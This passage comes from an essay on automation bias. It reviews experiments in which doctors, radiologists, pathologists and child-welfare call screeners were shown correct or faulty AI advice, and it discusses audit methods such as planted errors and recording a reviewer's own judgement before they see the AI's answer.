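These physicians came close to meeting all four conditions for real influence. They had the facts of each case, reasonable time and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT's advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted it.

The physicians with faulty advice still rejected much of it. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they must have been right in about 62 per cent of the three with errors:

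(90.5% + 62%) ÷ 2 ≈ 76%

So faulty advice misled them often, but far from always. The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a way to make physicians more alert. The researchers gave two groups, totalling 72 AI-trained physicians, six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained errors for both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. That group scored 7.6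 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

Because both groups received errors, the trial doesn't show whether a newer model's mistakes are easier or harder to resist. It also leaves some doubt about whether the physicians' own judgement improved. A physician who sees a red light may work out the diagnosis herself from the patient's symptoms, or she may trust the other three models more than ChatGPT. If all the models share a mistake, only working out the diagnosis herself would help the patient.

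### Whether experience protects against wrong output

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They rated each on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious, after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the radiologists would trust the product, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

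| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so the gap between the columns overstates how much wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy compared with working alone.

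Later studies also found that experience helps, and some found a larger effect. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the brain's blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the program had flagged something harmless. The three inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly not aneurysms without the program, but only seven with it. The three very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 both times.

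The program also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their willingness to believe it led to both the extra detections and the false alarms. A manager who told them to distrust it might reduce the false alarms but also cause them to miss some aneurysms again.

The largest recent difference by level of training comes from Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty trainee radiologists read 15 invented, text-only breast cases written with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was right for some trainees and wrong for others. The ten early-stage trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3 per cent of cases with a right estimate and 45.3 per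 cent of cases with a wrong one. For the ten advanced trainees, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 per cent.

However, a professional can resist wrong advice without judging the case carefully. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish an advanced trainee who reconsidered the case from one who dismissed the AI out of confidence. Someone who ignores all advice will resist every wrong suggestion but gain nothing from the right ones.

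Professionals may follow wrong output for reasons other than automation bias. Two of the radiologists who read the brain scans told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged spot even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. They had the technical permission to dismiss it, but thought that doing so might expose them to a lawsuit. An outsider who sees only the follow-up scan cannot tell whether the radiologist believed the software or feared being sued.

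People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. An official who signs a colleague's recommendation may therefore need testing as much as one who signs a computer's.

### The call screeners of Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It uses public records about the family to estimate the risk of later trouble, such as the county removing the child from home. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the call becomes a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who doesn't want to investigate needs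 a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some screeners the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

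Screeners investigated 66 per cent of the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated only 57 per cent of the calls that it had marked this way by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the rest.

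The higher investigation rate seems to have been justified. Among investigated families with scores in that range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The screeners had information that the faulty score left out. They knew what the caller had reported, which was not part of the program's calculation, and they could look up the correct history in the county's records. Suppose a neighbour reports that a young child is often alone at night, and the program counts no earlier reports about the family because its search has failed. A screener who finds four earlier reports in the records will worry about the child whatever the score, even if she doesn't realise that the program is broken.

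The question about relevant inputs should therefore include whether any of the reviewer's information reached her without passing through the software. If some did, she is much more likely to catch a mistake. The Cigna doctors who saw the same codes that PxDx used had little chance of noticing a patient whom the list had wrongly left out.

But independent information cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians in the message study could read the patients' own words. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that it helped the screeners to have learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also gave them only a number, without reasons, so they still had to work out what was happening in the family, whereas a physician given a finished reply has much less to do. Nobody has tested how much either factor contributed.

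If experience without the tool matters, the next generation of screeners may do less well. Some evidence for this comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Sánchez reports that after their clinics began using AI routinely, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4 per cent. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

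The Allegheny result has limits too. The county did not assign wrong scores at random, and a screener who ignored the tool would also have tracked the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. The screeners evidently did not ignore it, because their decisions moved closer to its scores after the county introduced it. More importantly, they still investigated most of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. Some of those calls may have deserved an investigation for other reasons, but the screeners' judgement was at best a partial safeguard.

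### Reading an override rate

Organisations often cite override rates to show that people are in charge. Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each check 1,000 yes-or-no results from the same program, 30 of which are wrong. Ana changes nothing, Ben changes the 30 wrong results, and Chloe changes 30 that were right.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results changed | 0 | 30 | 30 |
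| Override rate | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong results corrected | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Right results spoiled | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong results at the end | 30 | 0 | 60 |

Ben and Chloe have the same override rate, but Ben has removed every mistake and Chloe has doubled their number. Reporting only that rate would make Chloe look as useful as Ben, and both look more useful than Ana, who did less harm than Chloe. Both Ben and Chloe had real influence, since their judgement changed the outcome in 30 cases. This shows that they took part in deciding, but not whether their decisions were good.

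Chloe's mistake is plausible. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on a set of difficult cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76 per cent, hardly better than the 74 per cent scored by those who couldn't. The physicians with access may have asked it poor questions or dismissed its correct answers, but the trial didn't measure which.

The simplest way to tell Ben from Chloe is to have experts check the results they changed. This would miss the mistakes Ana accepted, because she changed no results. It also wouldn't help in a month when the program made no mistakes, since a careful reviewer and a careless one could both have an override rate of zero.

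### Planted errors

An auditor can solve both problems by secretly mixing cases with known answers into each reviewer's ordinary work. Suppose she gives each reviewer 20 wrong results and 20 right ones. Ben might reject 18 of the wrong results and none of the right ones. Ana would reject nothing. Someone who rejects 3 per cent of everything at random, to look independent, would on average reject fewer than one of each. The auditor needs the right results to detect a reviewer who rejects nearly everything.

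The planted errors have to resemble the program's real mistakes. If an auditor tests visa officers with an application in which a health scientist builds robots, most of them will probably notice, but that is weak evidence that they would notice a summary that left out her most relevant job. The auditor also has to keep the test from harming anyone, by using invented files or stopping the results before they take effect. Reviewers who learn about the test may start looking for the auditor's cases instead of judging every case properly.

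### A judgement recorded beforehand

The other method is to have the reviewer write down her own answer before she sees the program's. Suppose the program proposes "grant" for an application and she changes the result to "refuse". If she had first written "grant", she was probably not acting on her own view of the case. If she had first written "refuse", the override reflected her own view, and an expert can check whether it was mistaken.

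Ana's notes could reveal more about why she accepted the program's wrong answers in the 30 difficult cases. If she wrote the right answer first, the program changed her mind or she did not dare to contradict it. If she wrote the wrong answer herself, she made the same mistake as the program.

A trial with lung pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, shows how common this second possibility can be. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with its help, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake.

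In 81 of those 93 matches, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI. In only the other 12 did a pathologist who was right without the AI give its wrong answer when using it. Without the unaided readings, the researchers could have mistaken the shared errors for automation bias.

Twelve in 5,264 is about 0.2 per cent, which describes the risk to a typical patient when the AI is seldom wrong. A fairer measure of how dependable the pathologist is as a safeguard against the AI's errors counts only the readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right when working alone. The published totals allow for at most 39 of these, so the pathologists went along with the AI in at least three in ten of them (12 of 39).

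In at least 19 other readings, a pathologist was right when working alone but wrong when using the AI, even though the AI was right. Some of the 12 changes may therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the AI's influence.

When the answer is a number, a recorded judgement allows a finer measurement, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

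If a pathologist first estimates that 20 per cent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the program's estimate is 40 per cent, and she settles on 30 per cent, the weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the program's. Average weights can mislead, because a reviewer who adopts the program's estimate half the time and keeps her own otherwise has the same average as one who always settles midway between the two.

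Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the cancerous share of each of 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with a program's estimate. They estimated with a statistical model that the program influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. In about 7 per cent of the later estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of an important medical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the program.

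The researchers also limited the time for half the images. When hurried, the experts relied more on the program, and their answers were further from the truth when its output misled them, but they did not abandon right answers more often. So the question about time matters even for reviewers who have the information and skill to judge well.

Writing an answer first takes time, which is a reason to require it only for a random sample of cases. But if 30 results in 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 50 would contain only one or two errors, too few to show how a reviewer responds to mistakes, so an auditor would have to add planted errors. Recording an answer first seems to lose little of the AI's benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used AI as a second opinion scored 6.8 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who used it as a first opinion scored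 9.9 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was small enough to be due to chance.

### From simulations to real work

Nobody's health was at stake in most of these experiments. A physician replying to an invented patient may read less carefully than she would at work, because a bad reply can't lead to a malpractice suit, or more carefully, because she has no full waiting room and no manager counting her finished messages. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

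The participants also saw far more mistakes than most software makes. The advice was wrong in half the cases for some of Qazi's physicians, in 30 per cent of the main mammogram test and in 22 per cent of the drafted messages. The lung trial used the program's real output, which was wrong in 2.3 per cent of readings. Finding frequent mistakes may make people more suspicious, so reviewers might miss a larger share of errors at work, where errors are rare. The message researchers, quoted in Medical Economics, suggested that even in their study, the many correct drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

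Direct evidence shows that radiologists behave differently in a test. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared the original screening assessments with those of radiologists in a study that contained an unusually high proportion of cancers. Without AI, the study radiologists caught a much larger share of the cancers than the original radiologists had, but also raised more false alarms.

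Large trials with real patients are more reassuring about AI's overall effect. According to Sánchez, a Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the AI group had no more cancers between screenings than the other group. Radiologists can therefore do better overall with AI even if it sometimes misleads them. But the trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so it does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI.

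Most of the experiments also tested medical diagnosis, where the professional and the patient want the same thing. An insurance doctor reviewing a proposed refusal works for the company that would have to pay, and a visa officer may never learn that she refused an honest applicant. They could correct errors much less often than the professionals in these experiments, or more often where the decision is simpler. Researchers could, for example, test the rule that a clinician must review every WISeR refusal by planting wrong refusals among the requests those clinicians already review.
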